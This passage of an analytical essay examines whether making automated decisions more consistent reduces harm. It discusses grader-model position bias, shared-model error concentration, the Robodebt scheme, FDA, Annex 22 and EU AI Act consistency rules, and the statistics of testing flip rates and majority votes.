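Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than the formulas fitted to their judgments, by 74 percent to 72. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the financial ratios and found that most of the formulas predicted better than the officers. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) compared experts' hiring judgments with random weights applied consistently. The random weights did better in all three datasets, which covered 847 people. Like Goldberg's results, these point to two remedies, using a formula or, as Yu and Kuncel suggest, combining several experts' judgments.

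This is strong evidence that inconsistency makes experts' predictions worse, but correlation does not detect a constant bias. If a formula added five years to every prison sentence it recommended, its correlation with the right sentences would not change. The formulas also used a short list of numbers, and people already knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Nobody checks this for each weight in a language model, and the wording of a file can change the model's decision. The evidence therefore supports the benefit office's points formula better than it supports a model that reads the whole file.

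### Repeatable and wrong

Measurement specialists distinguish reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree, from validity, which is whether they measure the right thing. Supporters of algorithms accept the distinction. Tasioulas notes in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that Sunstein admits removing noise does not guarantee a correct decision, since an algorithm can be "noiselessly yet persistently wrong".

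In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) looked for this in grader models. They tested 21 models at temperature zero in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. In one test, the models chose the better of two answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that ignored the order would choose each position half the time.

Of the 16 models that the researchers also tested for repeatability, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but the answer in its favoured position won about 69 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, and the answer in its favoured position won about 62 percent of the time. On another set of questions, which had objectively correct answers, Qwen 3 8B agreed with the correct verdict only 64.5 percent of the time, so a developer who chose a grader by repeatability alone would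 have picked one of the least accurate models.

A model can be highly repeatable without being strongly biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as repeatable, at 0.977, but its preference for one position was only about four percentage points, and it agreed with 96 percent of the correct verdicts. Only two of the 16 models passed the researchers' threshold for high repeatability and also showed what they call severe position bias. An office therefore has to measure bias separately from repeatability. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in several newer models to make the comparison fair, so those models might behave differently in normal use.

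A repeatable decision can also be arbitrary. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and found that the networks performed worse on scans from other hospitals. Some machines stamped the word "PORTABLE" on their images, and the networks could use the stamp as a clue because patients scanned on portable machines were more likely to have pneumonia. A network that relies on the stamp can give the same diagnosis every time for a reason that has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. When equally accurate models disagree about a person, the decision depends on which one the developer happened to keep, even if that model always gives the same answer.

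### Which cases are alike

Noise means *unwanted* variation, so an office has to decide whether it wants any of the variation in its decisions before removing it. Suppose two claimants each score 11 points on the benefit formula, one point short of a grant. The first copes well with every activity that earned no points. The second can get dressed without help but takes an hour and then has to lie down, which the formula doesn't count. An official who refuses the first and grants the second has made different decisions on the same score, but the cases do differ if the benefit is meant for people who are too unwell to work.

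The principle that like cases should get like decisions does not settle which cases are alike. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, and only the purpose of a decision determines which ways matter. A formula always treats people with the same score alike, but the score may be the wrong basis for comparing them.

Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, makes this point against *Noise*, arguing that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein are wrong to suggest that letting people depart from rules is inherently noisy. Legal systems have long allowed judges to depart from a rule that would cause an injustice its makers did not foresee. If judges reliably recognise a good reason for an exception, the variation in their decisions reflects differences between the cases. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, give the example of college admissions. The most consistent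 method might be to look only at grades and test scores, but a college may also value an applicant's unusual experience or want a balanced class. They think the ideal may be some consistency with "some swerves for special cases", which they say are difficult for machines.

Their description fits scoring formulas better than language models. A language model can read that the claimant has to lie down after dressing, even if no form has a box for it. But it may not give that fact the right weight, since sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in Posner and Saran's experiment.

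Defenders of strict rules can reply that discretion helps only if people use it well, as Tasioulas accepts. In Goldberg's study, the psychologists' departures from their own formulas contained some insight but more error, and the patients would have received slightly better diagnoses without them. To check whether its officials do better, a benefit office can give several of them the same complete file. If most of them make an exception for the claimant who has to lie down, they are probably responding to something in the file. If only one in ten does, the claimant's chance of a grant depends mainly on which official opens the file, even if that one official is right.

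The law sometimes allows more than one correct answer. Suppose it permits any sentence from three to five years, and one defendant gets three years while another, whose case is indistinguishable, gets five. Tasioulas says intuitions differ about whether the second defendant has a complaint, though he is willing to count the difference as a failure of the rule of law. The error equation cannot measure this unfairness, because there is no single right sentence to calculate an error from. Consistency has a value of its own in such cases, and the injustice half of the third premise is strongest there.

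Equal treatment can still make things worse overall. If 30 days was the right sentence for Ng's two imaginary defendants, a model that gives both three years removes the inequality, but the one who would have served 30 days spends almost three more years in prison.

### Ten employers and one model

The error equation doesn't account for how mistakes are distributed across people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, and it wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants, the chance is one in five.

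If 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, the employers can expect to get about 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions wrong, whether or not they share a model. Almost everyone gets several offers if the mistakes are independent, but if the employers share a model, all ten reject the same 200 or so people and make offers to the other 800.

Being rejected everywhere is a different harm from being rejected once. If one employer refuses, for no good reason, to interview anyone whose surname begins with W, a qualified applicant called Walker can get a job elsewhere, but if every employer in the industry buys software with the same quirk, Walker can't work in that industry at all. That exclusion would be serious even if the rule had a sensible basis, and much harder to defend if it had none. This is why Solove and Matsumi argue that inconsistency can reduce the harm that bias does.

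Real employers are not independent, so the comparison exaggerates how well people do. If all ten share a prejudice against some group, they may all reject its members even if none of them uses software. Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence either, since developers often train their models on the same data. Panels of grader models have the same problem. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to graders whose verdicts are highly correlated.

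A better model can also reduce the total number of mistakes while concentrating them on fewer people. If the shared model wrongly rejected only 5 percent of qualified applicants, the 2,000 mistakes would fall to 500, but all ten employers would still reject the same 50 people, compared with almost nobody under the independent employers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to be rejected by all ten employers than by two.

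A claimant refused by a benefit office can't go to a competitor, but can apply again. If two officials each wrongly refuse 20 percent of valid claims, independently, the chance that both refuse a valid claim is 4 percent. If one deterministic model with the same error rate decides both times and the file is unchanged, the chance is still 20 percent.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple automated rule and no language model, repeated one mistake across a whole country. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

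The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the public inquiry, explains that averaging in effect assumed people had stable earnings all year. Many people on benefits do not, especially students and those without standard full-time hours. For example, a hypothetical student earns $13,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging over all 26 fortnights makes it look as if the student earned $500 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of such rules), the student would appear to have been overpaid by $200 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would demand $2,600 that the student did not owe.

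The robodebt calculation had no noise, so anyone with the same figures would have received the same false debt. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government took more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

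Officials who averaged incomes by hand under the same instructions would have produced the same false debts, so consistency did not cause this mistake. But the officials would have worked far more slowly, and some might have looked at the student's payslips and stopped. Automation let the government apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people without anyone having to look at each case.

### Is a uniform mistake easier to fix?

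Defenders of consistency reply that a mistake is easier to find when it always takes the same form. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare teams at a shooting range. When all of a team's shots land close together but away from the target, an observer can predict where the next one will land and starts to look for a cause, such as a bent sight, whereas scattered shots give no such clue.

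Statistics supports the view that consistent errors are easier to detect. Suppose the officials' estimates have a bias of two weeks and a noise of five. The uncertainty in an average of *n* estimates is about 5/√n weeks, so the office would need about 25 estimates with known answers for the bias to be twice the uncertainty. If a noiseless model is four weeks too high on every file, a single known answer reveals the error. A tester can also change only the claimant's sex and run the file again, which is impossible with an official who remembers the first version. Solove and Matsumi, though sceptical themselves, quote the law professor Orly Lobel's view that AI can detect discrimination early. Once the office finds the model's fault, it can correct every later decision with one change, whereas 200 officials would each need retraining.

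Robodebt supports only part of this reply. The government did eventually correct the error for everyone. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. But the fault was public knowledge by the end of 2016, when the scheme had already drawn heavy criticism, and the government kept relying solely on averaged income for almost three more years, until November 2019. Finding a uniform error does little for the people it harms unless someone has both the power and the will to stop it.

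A shared model can also remove one of the ways people discover mistakes. If one official refuses a claimant and another approves a neighbour with the same injury, the claimant has a reason to complain, but neither would notice anything odd if the same model had refused them both.

### Varying decisions on purpose

If a shared model always makes its mistakes about the same people, one remedy is to vary the decisions deliberately. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a developer keep several models and choose one at random for each decision. Suppose five models are equally accurate, and each wrongly rejects a different fifth of the qualified applicants. If every employer draws one of the five at random for each applicant, a qualified applicant still has a 20 percent chance of being wrongly rejected by any one employer. But the chance of rejection by all ten employers is back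 to about one in ten million, with no loss of accuracy.

The method does not help an applicant whom all five models wrongly reject. It also reduces accuracy if some of the models are worse than others. Within those limits, it suits goods such as jobs or college places when there are more qualified applicants than places. Many people regard a lottery among equally good candidates as fair.

A disability benefit is different because everyone who qualifies has a right to it, so losing a random draw would not justify refusing them. When a claim is borderline, the office can ask for more medical evidence or send the file to an official, so the claimant's income doesn't depend on a random number.

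Auditors can still check decisions that involve deliberate randomness. An employer can record the seed and the model it drew, so that an auditor can reproduce the result. It should also reuse the draw when an applicant resubmits the same application, since otherwise applicants could keep trying until they drew a favourable model.

Whether one model or several is better depends on how easily errors can be found and corrected. An employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so wrongful rejections usually go unnoticed. If employers use different models, an applicant wrongly rejected by one still has a chance with others. A false debt claim is easier to disprove, because the person may have payslips. If such evidence exists and the government acts on it promptly, a single rule is better than several with different faults, because the government can correct it for everyone.

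### When the premise holds

Less variation means less harm under these conditions:

1. People agree well enough on what a correct decision is to measure error.
2. The model's bias, measured case by case, does not outweigh the noise it removes. For yes-or-no decisions, the model makes fewer wrong decisions, weighted by how much harm each one does.
3. The variation it removes was mostly not a response to relevant facts.
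4. Its mistakes do not shut the same people out of every alternative, or someone can find and correct them quickly.

The first condition fails more often than it seems. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026) criticises the argument that people are entitled only to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. The argument assumes that everyone knows what "better" means. Even when all the facts are clear, a judge may be unsure whether a sentence should mainly punish the offender or prevent further crimes. The developer of a sentencing model usually has to choose an objective in advance. Sentences may then become more uniform, but only because the developer has settled a question the judge was still unsure about.

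Where the first condition fails, an office can still defend a uniform rule as equal treatment, but it cannot claim that the rule makes fewer mistakes. A benefit office can support that claim more easily for some decisions than for others. It can find out whether a claimant returned to work within a year, but no later event will show how much pain should entitle someone to a benefit.

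## What regulators ask for and how to test a consistency claim

An office can measure whether its system treats the same evidence the same way, even when nobody can establish which decision is right. Some regulators already require this before AI can be used where mistakes could injure people. But they define consistency differently, and none of their definitions covers everything a claimant might expect from it.

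### Locked algorithms in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave an early definition of a "locked" algorithm in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Such an algorithm "provides the same result each time the same input is applied" and does not change with use. The FDA's examples were look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. The AI devices it had allowed onto the market by then typically used locked algorithms. Adaptive algorithms, by contrast, keep learning after the device is on sale and may later give a different result for the same input.

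This definition combines determinism with a ban on learning during use. In the FDA's examples the two go together, but a language model may meet only the second condition. Its weights stay fixed during use, yet the same request can produce different answers.

The definition does not cover stability under rewording, because a retyped letter is a different input. It also does not cover stability across versions, because a manufacturer can still update a locked algorithm, although the FDA expected to review changes that went beyond what it had originally authorised. The FDA issued the paper only as a basis for discussion and stated that it was not draft guidance.

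On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued another discussion paper, this time on devices that use generative AI, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Suzuki notes that this paper and a September 2026 draft from Japan's device regulator both list reproducibility across repeated runs among the properties to evaluate. If regulators adopt that approach, a manufacturer would have to measure how much its device varies instead of declaring it locked.

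### A ban on varying outputs in medicines factories

The strictest wording is in *Annex 22*, a draft European rule on making medicines that the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) put out for comment in July 2025. It covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a model that accepts or rejects a product. For these critical uses, the draft allows only models that have stopped learning and that, "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs", so it excludes language models from them. A factory could still use language models for less critical work if a qualified person made sure the outputs were suitable.

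The draft treats determinism as a property of the type of model. Suzuki's tests suggest it depends at least as much on the server, because the same downloaded language model gave identical outputs when batch invariance was on and varying outputs when it was off. A company that ran such a model with batch invariance could pass the identical-outputs test and still fall under the ban.

The draft also requires a company to document any change to the model or the system around it, and to justify any decision not to test again. But the suggested measures are averages such as accuracy, so an update could pass while changing many individual decisions. The draft requires test data to include all common and rare variations in the input. This helps check whether rewording changes a decision, but a tester could meet the requirement without testing the model on the same case in two forms.

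Some companies wanted looser rules. ISPE, a pharmaceutical industry body, asked regulators to allow language models and other models with varying outputs in critical uses if companies rigorously evaluated and controlled them. The consultation suggested wider support for this, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop about it on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how safeguards could keep working after a model is updated, how much human oversight a factory would still need, and whether any critical decisions are ones for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

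Annex 22 still had no final text on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The draft had received about 1,300 comments, and EMA had said in February that it expected to finish by the end of the year. Suzuki reports that the drafting group has discussed admitting generative models under a risk-based approach, so the ban may be changed or dropped.

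### Consistent performance under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more kinds of decision but requires a weaker kind of consistency. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

The words "in those respects" refer to the level of performance, not to individual decisions. Two versions of a model can each be 90 percent accurate and still disagree on up to 20 percent of yes-or-no files. On a plain reading, a supplier that replaced one with the other would have kept its accuracy consistent. Another paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This might cover some effects of rewording, but the paragraph sets no limit on the flip rate. The Act leaves it to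 the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for benefits. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the article applies from 2 August 2028.

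The Act applies to systems in use before these dates only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefit office that installs a system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 15 applies.

### A test in seven steps

None of these texts ensures consistency in every sense, so an office that wants to rely on its system has to test for each sense itself. It could do so as follows.

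1. State the claim precisely. It should name the decision, the model version, the settings, the service and the kinds of file it covers. Nobody can test "our system is consistent", but anyone can test "two runs of the same file on this service give the same decision at least 99 percent of the time".

2. Choose the files. The office needs a random sample of ordinary claims and a separate set of close cases, and should report the results separately. Officials cannot reliably tell which files are close for the model, so the office has to find them with a few trial runs. It should then leave those runs out of the results, because it picked the files for having changed in them.

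3. Send every file again, unchanged, on several days and through each service the office might use. A one-day test can miss changes that appear only between days. The office should also decide in advance how to count a run that returns no usable answer. Suzuki had 39 such replies from the two GPT-6 models in the main experiment and counted each as different from every other run.

4. Change the layout, the wording and the order of the documents, one at a time. Two experts who have not seen the model's decisions should confirm that each new version contains the same evidence. The office then compares the flip rate with the one for unchanged files. If two runs disagree on 8 percent of unchanged files and on 11 percent when one copy is reworded, the rewording accounts for about three points.

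5. Compare the reasons and the cited evidence as well as the decisions. Exact matching would flag trivial differences, so Suzuki counted two runs as citing the same passage if their quotations overlapped at the same place in the same document. The office should also check that the quotations are real. Suzuki's program found between 88 and 100 percent of them in the source documents, depending on the deployment.

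6. Give the same files to the officials, and give each official some of the files again weeks later. Draft Annex 22 contains a related rule, that a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company cannot show this without first measuring how well its own staff do the job.

7. Keep the files and repeat the test after every update, and at intervals in between in case the supplier changes something without announcing it. Officials should read each file whose decision changes. If the office has adjusted its instructions until these particular files give stable decisions, it needs new files, because the old ones no longer show how the system handles claims it has not seen.

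The computing is cheap. Suzuki's main experiment used about 9,800 requests, some with prompts as long as a book, and cost an estimated $1,291, or roughly 13 cents per request. The experts' time would probably cost the office much more.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a similar audit that Google recommends for grader models. Developers score the same output several times, compare the grader with human experts, and run at least two different models on the same output. If repeated scores vary widely, the grading instructions may be ambiguous, in which case the developer should rewrite them before blaming the model.

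Google also advises measuring agreement with experts beyond what chance would produce. Suppose 95 of 100 outputs are acceptable. A grader that accepts everything agrees with the experts on 95 percent of them and is perfectly repeatable, but it misses all five faulty outputs. Its kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0, which means it agrees with the experts no more than chance would produce.

### How many runs and how many files

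A test in which nothing changes can still leave room for a lot of instability. Suppose that on each run of a file, the model has a probability *p* of departing from its expected decision. The chance that it never does so in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five identical decisions rule out only a model that departs from its usual decision in more than 45 percent of runs, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The same formula works for files, with *n* as the number of files tested and *p* as the share of all files whose decision would change in such a test.

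| Runs or files without a change | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even the 45 percent limit assumes that the office knew which decision to expect, for example from an existing record. If the office only checks whether five new runs agree with one another, a coin would pass by landing five heads or five tails, which happens 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25 percent of the time. Ruling out a coin toss at 95 percent confidence therefore takes six matching runs, which a coin would produce only about 3 percent of the time.

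The number of runs matters most to someone examining a single decision, such as a tribunal hearing one claimant's appeal. A claim about the whole system depends more on the number of files. Several of the deployments Suzuki tested changed no labels on the 70 prompts in a day, which leaves an upper limit of 4.2 percent on the share of cases that change. In an office with 100,000 claims a year, the decision could still change within five runs for up to 4,200 of them.

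That limit also assumes the files are independent and typical of the office's work. Suzuki's 70 prompts came from only 49 different pairings of a device with a requirement. If prompts from the same pairing always behaved alike, the sample would effectively contain 49 cases, and the limit would be 5.9 percent.

To support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of files change, the office needs 299 files with no changes. If it plans to allow one change, it needs 473 files. It has to choose the sample size in advance, because an office that keeps adding files until the result looks good will eventually pass by luck.

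Showing that one service is more consistent than another takes more data than one might expect. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label on four prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. If both services were equally stable, each change would be equally likely to occur on either one, so the chance of all four occurring on the same service would be 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5 percent. Bringing that chance below 5 percent would take six changed prompts, all on the same service.

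### Taking a majority vote

If the test finds that decisions vary, the office could run every file five times and use the majority decision. Suppose the model gives its less common decision with probability *q* on each run, independently of the others. That decision wins the vote if it comes up at least three times, which has probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

| Share of runs with the minority decision | Minority decision wins the vote | Two single runs disagree | Two votes disagree |
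|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 16% | 42% | 27% |
| 45% | 41% | 49.5% | 48% |

Voting works very well when the model strongly favours one decision, but it does almost nothing for near-ties, which are the main reason to use it. Adding runs helps only slowly. If the model gives the less common of two decisions 45 percent of the time, that decision still wins about 16 percent of votes with 101 runs, and it takes more than 500 runs to get this below 1 percent.

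The runs may not be independent either. On a few prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave one label five times on one day and a different label five times on the next. A vote would have been unanimous on both days, but the decision would have changed. On a deterministic server all five runs are the same, so voting adds nothing. The office would do better to vote across five different layouts of the file, which also reduces the effect of any one layout.

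Voting also does not make the decision correct. If the model gives the correct decision in 45 percent of runs, voting lowers the claimant's chance of getting it from 45 to 41 percent, and with enough runs the vote would be wrong nearly every time.

### Sending unstable files to a person

The office could send a file to an official whenever the five runs disagree, instead of accepting the majority decision. This catches 93 percent of files on which each run has a 45 percent chance of producing the less likely decision, but only 41 percent of those on which that chance is 10 percent. Whether an official reviews a file in the second group is close to a coin toss, so two claimants with equally unstable files may get different treatment.

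A deterministic system can avoid this by using its scores. Draft Annex 22 suggests that a model should log its confidence in each result and that the company should consider marking results with very low confidence as "undecided". The office could refer a file to an official whenever "grant" and "refuse" score within ten points of each other, and the same file would be referred every time. This method works less well for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

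Referral changes the original argument for using a model. Suppose two officials would disagree on 20 percent of all files, and the model is unstable on 10 percent of them. Close cases for the model are often hard for people too, so suppose the officials would disagree on 40 percent of the unstable files. If those files are referred, the share of all cases in which the outcome depends on the choice of official falls from 20 percent to 4 percent (0.1 × 0.4). This is a large improvement overall, but claimants whose files are referred face a 40 percent chance of disagreement between officials, compared with 20 percent for the average claimant before.

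The second premise would then have to be that a model gives the same decision every time on most files and can identify the rest. This is weaker than Kahneman's claim that an algorithm will always return the same answer to the same problem, but it is easier to defend and test. It also partly avoids his worry that people would override the algorithm too often if allowed to, because the system chooses the files rather than the official.

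An official can also ask the claimant's doctor for more information, which rerunning the model cannot do. But the official should reach a decision before seeing the model's. Suzuki cites research showing that even expert users rely too much on automated suggestions, and an official who sees three grants and two refusals may side with the majority.

Referring unstable files does not catch mistakes that the model makes consistently. In Pharmaceutical Online, the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to rate the severity of incidents in its factories. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. But the tool never rated an incident at one site above medium, even though some deserved a high rating. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it gave lower ratings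 to reports that lacked words such as "sterile". People noticed the pattern only when they looked at several months of ratings together.

A benefit office therefore also needs officials to decide a random sample of the files on which the model is stable, and to break down the results by region, type of illness and any other group that might matter. If the officials read 299 such files and find no wrong decisions, the error rate on stable files is probably below 1 percent.

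Those officials need checking as well. Under draft Annex 22, if a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it should monitor that person's "training and consistent performance" as it would any other manual process. Bhandari thinks this is the harder part, since most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. An office that refers 10,000 files a year would have to keep measuring the noise among its officials, even though it adopted the model to avoid that noise.
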